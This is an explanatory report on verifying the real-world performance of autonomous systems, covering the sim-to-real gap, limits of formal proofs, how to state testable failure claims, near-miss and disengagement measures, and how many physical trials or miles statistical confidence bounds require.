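# Verifying the performance of autonomous systems in the real world

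## What a real-world performance measure is, and what simulation leaves open

An autonomous system is a physical machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each action. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, walking robots and robot arms that pick up objects they have not handled before. A *policy* usually makes the decisions. It is software, often a trained neural network, that turns camera images and other observations into actions. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) adds that the surroundings must be complex and unpredictable. Under that definition, a robot on an assembly line is automated rather than autonomous, because its builders control the surroundings so tightly that they can predict everything it will do.

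Verification is the process of determining whether a system meets its requirements. Because an autonomous system's surroundings are unpredictable, it cannot be tested in every situation, so verification tends to produce a failure rate. The rate is useful only when stated with its uncertainty and the conditions it applies to. A figure that includes both is a *verification measure*, such as "fewer than 2 dropped parcels per 1,000, with 95% confidence, on dry floors in daylight". The figure "99.8% reliable" is not a verification measure because it omits both.

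### Design, machine and purpose

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car required to have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers can work on whether the design meets this requirement by running the software against a model of the car and the road. Only measurements on physical cars, with flaws such as worn tyres or a slightly crooked camera, can show whether the cars themselves meet it. The requirement also has to suit the use, and a daylight accident rate, however well established, is no help to a taxi firm that works nights.

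People who verify computer chips encountered the same division decades ago. The computer scientist Michael Gordon built the proof software used in a landmark proof about VIPER, a 32-bit microprocessor for military use. A memoir, *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* (2018), repeats a caution that such a proof connects two models, which have an "uncheckable and possibly imperfect relation" to what the designer wanted and to the physical chip.

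### Four terms

The *operating conditions* are the places, weather, speeds and tasks a machine is designed for. In driving, these are called the operational design domain (ODD). The *operational profile* adds how often each condition occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat it as a probability distribution over the situations inside the ODD.

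The profile can affect the failure rate as much as the machine does. For example, a warehouse robot might drop one box in 1,000 on a dry floor and one in 50 on a wet one. In a building where 1% of its trips cross a wet floor, it would drop about 1.2 boxes per 1,000. In a building where 20% do, it would drop 4.8 per 1,000. The failure rate is about four times as high in the second building, even though the robot and the list of conditions ("dry and wet floors") are the same.

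Trials are *independent* when the tester draws them all from the same distribution and the outcome of one does not affect another. Fifty attempts at the same mug in the same spot are a poor substitute for fifty attempts at different mugs in different spots. A software update halfway through a test is also a problem, because it can change the failure rate, which the usual formulas assume is constant. Zhao and colleagues accept that assumption as a useful approximation but warn that updates and changing surroundings can invalidate it.

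A *confidence bound* is a limit that the tester computes from the data, using a method that gives a false limit at most a stated share of the time, usually 5%. If twenty careful testers each publish a bound for a different machine, about one of them may well be false.

### What 10,000 clean runs establish

Now suppose a team puts its policy through 10,000 independent simulated trials and sees no failure. The team can state, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 simulated trials. If the simulated failure rate were as high as that, a clean sheet of 10,000 would come up only about one time in twenty. (In the notation of Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, N clean runs give a confidence of 1 − (1 − ε)^N that the failure rate is at most ε.)

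This is a *simulation-only guarantee*, meaning a bound or proof that holds for a simulator or a mathematical model but that nobody has checked against the physical machine by measurement. It is easy to misread. If the simulated rain never wets the lens, and the real machine misjudges one object in a hundred through a wet lens, the machine fails in the rain more than thirty times as often as the bound would suggest, though the bound is still correct for the simulator. A million simulated runs without a failure would tighten the bound to 3 in a million but add no information about the machine. Akella and colleagues also derive a bound for a model, but they rely on it for hardware, including a four-legged robot, only after measuring how far the hardware departs from the model.

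The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the physical system does. Recent experiments have measured it. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on a 3D-printed robot arm, whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and in a simulated copy of the arm's workspace. Each policy ran with identical weights in both settings, over the same 45 arrangements of objects on a table. None of the policies had trained on real data from that set-up.

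| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol writing code, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 |

All five policies succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but simulation still ranked them correctly. Hickok suggests treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. That may hold for this arm, but it does not hold in general. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy named π0 stacked dishware in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones.

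A policy that scores high in simulation can still do much worse in the real world. *R2S-EGO* (2026) compared humanoid-robot policies trained in two simulated scenes. Policies from one scene succeeded in 87.2% of simulated trials and 10.0% of real ones, while policies from the other succeeded in 97.6% and 82.5%. The real-world percentages are rough because there were only 40 real trials per scene, but the difference between the scenes grew from about 10 percentage points in simulation to more than 70 on the robot.

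Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator gentler than reality produces false confidence, while one that is harsher or merely wrong produces false alarms. Engineers then spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

### A proof about a model has the same limit

Mathematical proof can look like a way out, since a proof covers every case and a test only samples them. But they are all cases of the model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, uses Newton's mechanics to prove how much distance a car must keep from the one in front. For two cars at the same speed *v*, the distance is

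d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v² / 2B

Here ρ is the response time of the car behind, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the least braking it can count on, and *B* is the hardest braking of the car in front. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives example distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a car in front that brakes at up to 1g. The car behind needs a gap of 40.5 metres if it can brake at at least 0.6g, and 695.3 metres on ice, where it may manage only 0.05g.

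The theorem is equally valid in both cases, which differ in a fact about the tyres and road surface that the car has to estimate. If the car's software assumes 0.6g on a road that allows 0.05g, the car drives some 650 metres too close, even though the proof is correct.

Koopman and colleagues list other ways that real driving can break the assumptions: brakes can fade, a boulder can stop the front car faster than any brake could, or the front car can slide backwards down an icy hill. They also found a flaw in the formula. It compares only the places where the two cars come to rest, so it can pass a case in which the rear car has better brakes and would stop behind the front car's final position, but would hit the front car before getting there.

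Ordinary software has the same trouble where a proof's coverage ends. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that run across several networked computers and had machine-checked proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the team spent more than eight months looking. That is a real success for proof, since unverified systems have many protocol bugs. All 16 came from false assumptions about the parts around the verified code. One server crashed because its programmers had assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. *Computational Logic* (2017) accordingly treats it as a misconception that proof removes the need for testing.

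### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) separates differences between the simulated and real environments from the difference in a policy's performance between them. The distinction is useful because a simulator can have many errors that don't affect a given policy, while a single error, such as the wrong friction for an object the robot has to hold, can make the policy perform very differently in the real world.

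Sensors are a common source of differences between simulation and the real world. Many simulators render camera images as if through an ideal pinhole, without lens flare or rolling-shutter distortion. They often add random noise of a fixed size, whereas the noise in a real sensor varies with temperature, motion and the surface in view. Lidar measures distance with laser light, so its readings depend on how each material reflects that light. Practitioners at several companies raised the problem of materials and reflections in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), and they judged a simulator's fidelity by the purpose of the test.

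For robot arms, contact and friction are the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and objects alternate between sticking and slipping. To run fast, simulators model contact at single points and use a simplified law of friction. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) compared five models on a real two-armed robot and in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, before and after a repair to its physics engine. The repair raised the rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.40 to 0.97. Before the repair, the model that ranked first in simulation came fourth on the real robot. The real ranking is uncertain, though, because the top four models were within four successes of one another in 30 trials.

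A single wrong quantity in a simulation can make a system perform much better there than in the real world. In Hickok's experiment, GR00T N1.7 put a single object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials and 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm displaced it more easily. Hickok attributes most of the low real scores on the bin tasks to this difference.

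People are harder to model than bins. Simulated humans typically follow preset motions with a few basic reactions, but on real roads a vehicle must also respond to people such as police officers directing traffic by hand. At the end of November 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after taxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An earlier recall that year followed incidents in which taxis drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

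Engineers know about closed ramps and traffic police and can add them to a simulator. Leahy and colleagues are more concerned about "unknown unknowns", conditions that nobody anticipated at design time, so nobody can model them in advance. These become more likely when the surroundings change, when an operator moves the machine somewhere new, or when the machine alters the place it works in.

The last source is timing. A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded force at once. A real motor lags, its drive electronics add hundreds of microseconds, and messages between computers arrive late or get lost. Simulators also commonly pause while a large model computes its next move. Hickok's language-model agent took a median of 197 seconds of real time per trial, against 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, but its time limit excluded computing time, both in simulation and on the real arm. Objects on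 a conveyor belt would have kept moving while the agent computed.

### Why engineers simulate all the same

Simulation is cheap, repeatable and harmless. A simulated pedestrian can step in front of a car 10,000 times at the same speed and angle without anyone getting hurt, and modern simulators run thousands of robots at once. A road test exposes other road users to the failures that the testers hope to find. Road testing can also require an impractical amount of driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, that a driverless car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence.

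Simulation is often good at comparisons too, as the order of Hickok's five policies suggests, but good comparisons in one set-up do not guarantee them in another. Hickok cites a re-test of another simulator, SIMPLER, whose ranking agreed only weakly with the real one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report one setting in which the correlation between simulated and real outcomes was about −0.05, so the simulated results did not help predict the real ones. They found this through *paired trials*, which run the same situations in simulation and in the real world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that most studies of robot agents that write their own code have no such trials, and asks researchers to state how many they ran, if any.

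### The order of the work

Measuring the physical machine's performance starts with a claim that specifies which event counts as a failure, over how many miles, hours or trials, and in which operating conditions. The claim determines how many physical trials the test needs, and it is better to work out that number before spending money on them. The tester then runs the trials on the real machine. Other evidence can add to them, such as simulated runs, if paired trials have shown how the simulator's results relate to the machine's, or a proof whose assumptions somebody has checked on the hardware. The tester has to keep checking the claim once the machine is in operation, because software changes, tyres wear, and operating conditions eventually change too, for example when a daytime taxi service starts running at night.

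## Stating the claim: the event, the exposure and the operating conditions

A claim about a machine's performance is testable only if some result would count against it. "Our delivery robot crosses streets safely" does not meet that standard, because its maker can explain away any accident: it was raining, the software has changed since, or the robot only stopped, which isn't a failure. A claim about an imaginary robot, the D2, leaves much less room:

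> By day, on dry streets in the Harbour district, the D2 robot with software version 4.2 fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 street crossings, with 95% confidence.

For this claim, a crossing runs from one kerb to the other. The robot fails if it touches a person or vehicle, if it is still in the road after 30 seconds, or if a human operator takes control. The tester picks the crossings at random from the routes of ordinary deliveries.

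| Part of the claim | What the claim specifies | What the maker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | Contact, 30 seconds in the road, or a takeover | Decide after a robot has blocked a bus that blocking a bus is not a failure |
| Exposure | Crossings, from kerb to kerb | Report failures per mile and add miles of empty pavement |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, dry streets, Harbour district | Blame any failure on rain, dusk or an unfamiliar street |
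| Operational profile | Random crossings from real delivery routes | Test at quiet crossings, or reject a bad result because the tester chose busy ones |
| Threshold | 1 in 1,000 | Call any number of failures acceptable |
| Confidence level | 95% | Offer ten clean crossings as proof, although a robot that fails 1 time in 20 has a 60% chance of managing that |
| Version | D2 hardware, software 4.2 | Attribute every failure to the previous version |

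A test of this claim can end in three ways. Five failures in 1,000 crossings would be strong evidence against the claim, because a robot exactly at the threshold would fail five or more times in only about 4 of every 1,000 such tests. A long enough run without failures supports the claim. A single failure in 1,000 crossings isn't strong evidence either way, so the tester has to continue or report that the question is open.

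### Conditions and version in a real rulebook

In April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for driverless vehicles in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The part on commercial service, *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*, requires a manufacturer to identify the operational design domain and to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. Most car manufacturers must also log at least 50,000 test miles "throughout" that domain. The word "throughout" does not fix a profile, meaning the share of miles for each type of road or weather, so a manufacturer could drive most of those miles on easy roads.

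The testing rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* list the changes that require the holder of a driverless permit to apply again. They include a new type of road, a new area, different days or hours, a different vehicle model, and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. A software update is not on the list, although the department can ask for the version number when it investigates an incident. A statistical claim, however, has to name the software version.

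### Failures per crossing or per mile

The delivery-robot claim is stated in failures per crossing. Analysts usually handle such claims with the *Bernoulli model*, in which the trials (here, crossings) are independent and each fails with the same probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier example of 10,000 simulated runs.

The alternative is to count failures over continuous exposure, such as miles or hours. The *Poisson model* assumes that failures occur at a constant average rate λ and that failures on one stretch of road don't affect the chance of failure on another. The chance of driving *m* miles without a failure is then e^(−λm).

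For rare failures, the two formulas give nearly the same answer. At one failure per 1,000 units, both put the chance of 1,000 clean units at 36.8%. The choice of unit therefore depends on where the risk arises. If the robot fails once in 1,000 crossings, it will fail about twice per 1,000 miles in a suburb with two crossings per mile, and about ten times per 1,000 miles in a city centre with ten crossings per mile. A per-mile figure from the suburb would understate the city-centre failure rate by a factor of five. Miles are a better unit for hazards spread along the whole route, such as a burst tyre on a motorway.

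In their work on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario as

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here *x* is one fully specified situation, I(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The integral weights each situation by Op(x), so a tester who picks the junctions by hand replaces Op with their own distribution and measures a different quantity.

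The assumption that trials are independent deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. If the D2 sets out with a smeared camera, the smear affects every crossing on that delivery, so ten crossings provide much less information than ten independent trials. Zhao and colleagues allow a trip, a mission or a scenario to count as the trial, as long as the assessor can justify the assumptions at that level. The tester of the D2 could use one random crossing from each delivery, or treat the whole delivery as the trial. Treating the delivery as the trial would also require a different threshold. If each delivery had ten independent crossings, 1 failure in 1,000 crossings would mean a failure in about 1 in 100 deliveries.

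Software updates can break the other assumption, a constant failure rate, though keeping the software version fixed avoids most of this problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give one argument for assuming a constant rate as a first approximation. A simple backup system without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might catch so many of the main software's failures that the overall rate hardly changes. They also mention a study in which accident rates appeared constant over time, but they don't consider it enough to justify the assumption.

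### Three kinds of threshold

An absolute threshold, such as 1 failure in 1,000 crossings, is the easiest to test because it doesn't depend on data about anything else, but somebody has to justify the number. At that rate, a fleet that makes 5,000 crossings a day would average five failures a day, which may be tolerable if robots get stuck in the road but not if they collide with something.

The public tends to ask how an autonomous system compares with a human, which requires a human benchmark. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use a figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013. Such a benchmark is itself uncertain, and it has to cover the same event on similar roads (a later section explains how to match them). The D2 has no obvious human counterpart, because a courier on foot crosses the same streets but doesn't stall in front of buses.

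The claim "no worse than the previous version" suits a company that updates its software often. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out that regulators already accept similar claims: a medical device can be "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, and European railways use "globally at least equivalent". The threshold needs a margin because no finite test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, but small margins compound. If each update may fail 10% more often than the one before, the tenth can fail 2.6 times as often as the original and still pass every comparison. Setting an absolute ceiling on the failure rate as well prevents this.

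The claim should also specify whether its confidence level is classical or Bayesian. Classical confidence, used for the bounds described earlier, limits how often the method gives a false answer. In the Bayesian sense, 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the threshold, given the test results and the assessor's prior beliefs. The same data can support a 95% confidence claim in one sense but not the other.

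### Rare harm and frequent near misses

People want the claim to be about serious harm. But at the American rate above, one death per 92 million miles, a test fleet would probably not have a single death even if it drove several times worse than people do. Near misses and hard braking are far more common, and a team can count them within weeks, but it is difficult to show that they predict harm.

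The choice of event can also decide the result of a test. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) gives three alternative pass criteria for the same kind of test: no collision, a time-to-collision that stays above 1 second, or a "brake threat number" that stays below 0.8. The brake threat number is the braking a car needs divided by the braking it has available, so a car with a number above 1 cannot stop in time. A car that brakes at its limit and stops just short of another car's bumper passes on the first criterion and fails on the third. The test can't refute the team's claim if the team picks its criterion after the run.

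*Time-to-collision* is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. On a straight road, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second has 2 seconds left when it is 30 metres from a stationary van. For turning and crossing traffic, analysts treat each vehicle as a rectangle and project its corners along the relative velocity. If a projected line meets the other rectangle, the distance along that line divided by the relative speed gives the time. If none does, the time is infinite.

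Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single near-miss measure is valid everywhere. The straight-line version suits cars that follow one another, and the two-dimensional version extends to crossing paths. Another measure for pedestrians and crossing traffic is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. It would suit the D2 well, but it is only available after the encounter is over. A sensor system can also score well at detecting objects and still produce tracks too unstable to infer near misses from.

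Hard braking is simpler to record. The California DMV now requires companies that test driverless cars to report each braking event with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second and a loss of speed of at least 3 m/s, on roads with a posted limit of 35 mph or more. Two engineers with the same log would count the same events, which is what a claim needs. But the definition excludes emergency stops on 25 mph residential streets. It also excludes failures to brake, so a car that doesn't detect cyclists can still have few hard-braking events on record.

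The best evidence linking hard braking to crashes comes from human drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking data from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. Stretches with observed hard braking outnumbered those with reported crashes by 18 to 1. Crashes were more frequent where drivers braked hard more often, even after the analysis adjusted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, with more than 80 crashes in ten years, had a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for California freeways.

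The link was much stronger in Virginia, where the regression coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02, so a conversion from braking to crashes that worked in one state would fail in the other. The study also compares places, and a dangerous junction makes everyone brake, so it doesn't show that a robotaxi that brakes hard half as often as its rival will crash half as often. Li and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers set for a valid substitute for crashes: it should have similar causes, and its frequency should correlate strongly with that of crashes. Their data bear on the correlation, but similar causes are doubtful for autonomous vehicles, whose crashes may come from perception errors that human drivers don't make.

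### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory offers a way to turn near misses into an estimated number of crashes. Hydrologists use the same statistics to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, applied it to five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. The calculation has five steps:

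1. Find the smallest time-to-collision in each encounter and reverse its sign. An encounter that came within 0.4 seconds scores −0.4, and a crash scores 0.
2. Choose a threshold *u*, such as −1.1, and keep only the encounters that score above it.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed *u*. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which determines how fast the tail thins out.
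4. Extend the curve to zero. The probability that an encounter beyond the threshold is a crash is R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).
5. Scale the result up from the hours observed to a year.

The result of the fourth step is very sensitive to ξ. With u = −1.1 and σ = 0.3, about 1 in 740 of these encounters would be a crash if ξ is −0.20, but only about 1 in 21,000 if ξ is −0.25. Both values lie within the range that Liu and colleagues obtained from repeated simulations of a single junction.

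Their validation used real crashes but simulated near misses. For each junction they ran five one-hour simulations, with simulated drivers trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023, which averaged 0.33 to 2.67 a year per junction. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% interval around the real rate. The junction with the most crashes had a predicted rate of 4.25 a year and a real rate of 2.67. Near misses from a standard rule-based simulator gave no usable prediction at any junction.

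This result is encouraging but weaker than "five out of five" sounds. There were only 17 real crashes, so the intervals are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five hours before fitting, only three predictions fell inside, and one prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. Their formula for the last step multiplies R by time alone, but R applies to one encounter already beyond the threshold, so calculating a yearly total would normally require the number of such encounters as well.

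The simulator's own crashes were no help at all. At one junction they implied 47,304 crashes a year, and at others none.

Other researchers have applied the theory to recorded driving, including data collected by autonomous vehicles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) identifies a significant threat to such estimates: the theory's mathematical conditions may not hold. Whether they do depends partly on the near-miss measure. Extrapolation is a particular worry for machines because it treats crashes as the far end of the same distribution as near misses. A robot that usually stops in good time but occasionally fails to see a dark van may have collisions with hardly any near misses beforehand.

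For now, a near-miss rate is best kept as a separate claim, with its own event and threshold. It can reveal a problem early, but a good rate should not replace the count of failures in the D2's claim until somebody has shown how the two are related for that kind of robot.

### Why human takeovers are a poor safety measure

A *disengagement* is a switch from autonomous driving to human control during a test. Either the system detects a problem and hands over control, or the safety driver chooses to take over. California published disengagement counts for years, and they were tempting as a measure because disengagements are much more frequent than crashes.

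The number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that a nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, while a dangerous moment that neither driver nor car notices goes unrecorded if luck prevents a crash. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, so takeovers can fall partly because drivers miss a larger share of the remaining failures. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less, which would make the testing more dangerous.

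A falling trend has a further weakness. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. These models extrapolate how quickly failures decline as engineers fix bugs. The paper checked past forecasts against what happened next, used the errors to correct later forecasts, and recommended the method for planning tests but not for judging safety.

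A car can improve on average even if some updates make it worse. Suppose takeovers have halved every year for four years, and this morning's update makes the car misread temporary traffic lights. The forecast will not change until failures start to occur, even though the updated car is already on the road. To rely on the trend, a company would need evidence that each update makes the car safer, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues think such an argument may be infeasible.

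California has since dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report every takeover in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The new count is more relevant, but it still misses any malfunction the test driver did not react to.

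The D2 raises the same problem because its operators can take control remotely. If takeovers didn't count as failures, an alert operator could rescue the robot every time and give it a perfect record. The claim therefore counts any takeover during a crossing as a failure, whatever the operator's reason. A nervous operator can make the robot look worse than it is, but that error is safer than making it look better. If an inattentive operator fails to take over, a collision or a robot stuck in the road will still be counted, provided that the tester identifies these failures from video of every crossing and not from the operator's log.

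## How many physical trials or miles a claim needs

To support the D2's claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 crossings with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 2,995 crossings with no failures. The same calculation works for any machine whose trials are independent and whose failure rate stays constant.

### A test without failures

The rule starts from the Bernoulli model's chance of a clean test, (1 − p)^n. The tester wants *n* to be so large that a robot at the threshold would have a clean test only 5% of the time:

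(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. For p = 0.001, the exact formula gives 2,995 after rounding up. The tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) show that the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence, at which the D2 would need 4,603 clean crossings. A stricter threshold adds many more crossings than higher confidence does. A threshold of 1 failure in 10,000 crossings, at 95% confidence, requires 29,956 clean crossings.

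The 3/p rule gives the smallest test that can support the claim, but a good robot may well fail a test of that size. A robot that fails once in 2,000 crossings is twice as good as the claim requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 crossings without a failure. Even a robot that fails once in 10,000 crossings would fail about one such test in four.

A test without failures is also weaker evidence of future reliability than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and then sees no failures for a period t₀, should put the probability of no failures for a further period *t* at t₀/(t₀ + t). A second failure-free period as long as the first therefore has an even chance. If a fleet of D2s made 5,000 crossings on its first day, after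 a test of 2,995 crossings without a failure, the chance of a day without failures would be 37%.

### When the machine fails during the test

One failure doesn't sink the claim, but it does make the test longer. The usual tool for counting failed trials is the *Clopper-Pearson* bound. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure probability is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

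Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, which gives the earlier rule.

For failures per mile or per hour, the exact Poisson bound does the same job. The tester solves for μ, the expected number of failures over the whole test:

Σ e^(−μ) μⁱ / i! = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

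Dividing μ by the miles driven gives the upper limit on the failure rate. Particle physicists use this bound for rare events, and the values of μ below come from the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026). The last column applies them to the American road death rate.

| Failures in the test | Upper limit μ on expected failures | Crossings needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | Miles needed to show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
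|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,742 | 435 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,752 | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 16,959 | 1.56 billion |

The D2 can therefore fail ten times in 16,959 crossings and still support its claim. Its observed failure rate would be 0.59 per 1,000, far enough below the threshold to allow for luck.

Statistical software often prints a two-sided interval instead, with both a lower and an upper limit. Its upper limit is higher because the 5% chance of error is split between the two ends. With zero observed failures, it is 3.69 expected failures rather than 3.00, according to McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*. Either interval is valid, but the tester has to choose before the test. The Particle Data Group warns that choosing after seeing the data can make the bound wrong more often than stated.

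### What the formulas imply for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how safe they were compared with American drivers. Google's test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. The benchmarks were American drivers' death rate and their rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

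| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

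A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

The larger figures come from the number of deaths that a precise estimate requires. After *x* failures, the relative uncertainty is about 1.96/√x, so an estimate to within 20% takes 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. For the comparison with human drivers, the formula is

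n = λ (1.645 + 0.842)² / (λ₀ − λ)²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the cars' true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. The 0.842 gives cars that really are safer an 80% chance of showing it. Without that second number the answer falls to 5 billion miles, but the safer cars would then have only an even chance of passing. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles.

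The formula is unreliable for large improvements because it uses a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend when the expected number of failures is above 30. For cars with one fifth of the human death rate, it gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. The exact Poisson bound gives about 578 million miles with at most two deaths, and these cars would pass that test 87% of the time. Driverless fleets have now driven hundreds of millions of miles, so a comparison that looked hopeless in 2016 is within reach for cars that are much safer than people. A later section examines the fleets' records.

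Kalra and Paddock describe their results as optimistic. They treat the human rate as exactly known, although it comes from a single year and many minor crashes go unreported. Human driving also changes. American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout a test lasting 12.5 or even 500 years, which would be undesirable. Evidence from before the road test can raise or lower the required mileage, as the next section explains.

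Many robots have less demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs. If one failure in 1,000 miles is acceptable, about 3,000 miles without a failure are enough.

### Failure rates near one in a billion hours

At the other extreme, civil aviation requires some critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this limit is reasonable, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But under the 3/p rule, demonstrating that a system meets the limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

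Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

A feasible test can't distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that misses it badly. A system that meets the requirement will complete a million hours of testing without a failure 99.9% of the time, and one that fails 100 times too often will do so 90% of the time. Because a failure-free test is almost equally likely in both cases, it gives hardly any reason to believe one rather than the other, whatever formula is used to analyze the result.

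One way engineers have tried to get round the problem is to extrapolate from past bug fixes, as the reliability-growth models for disengagements do. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as its testers removed bugs. According to the fitted trend, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs in all, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. They cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

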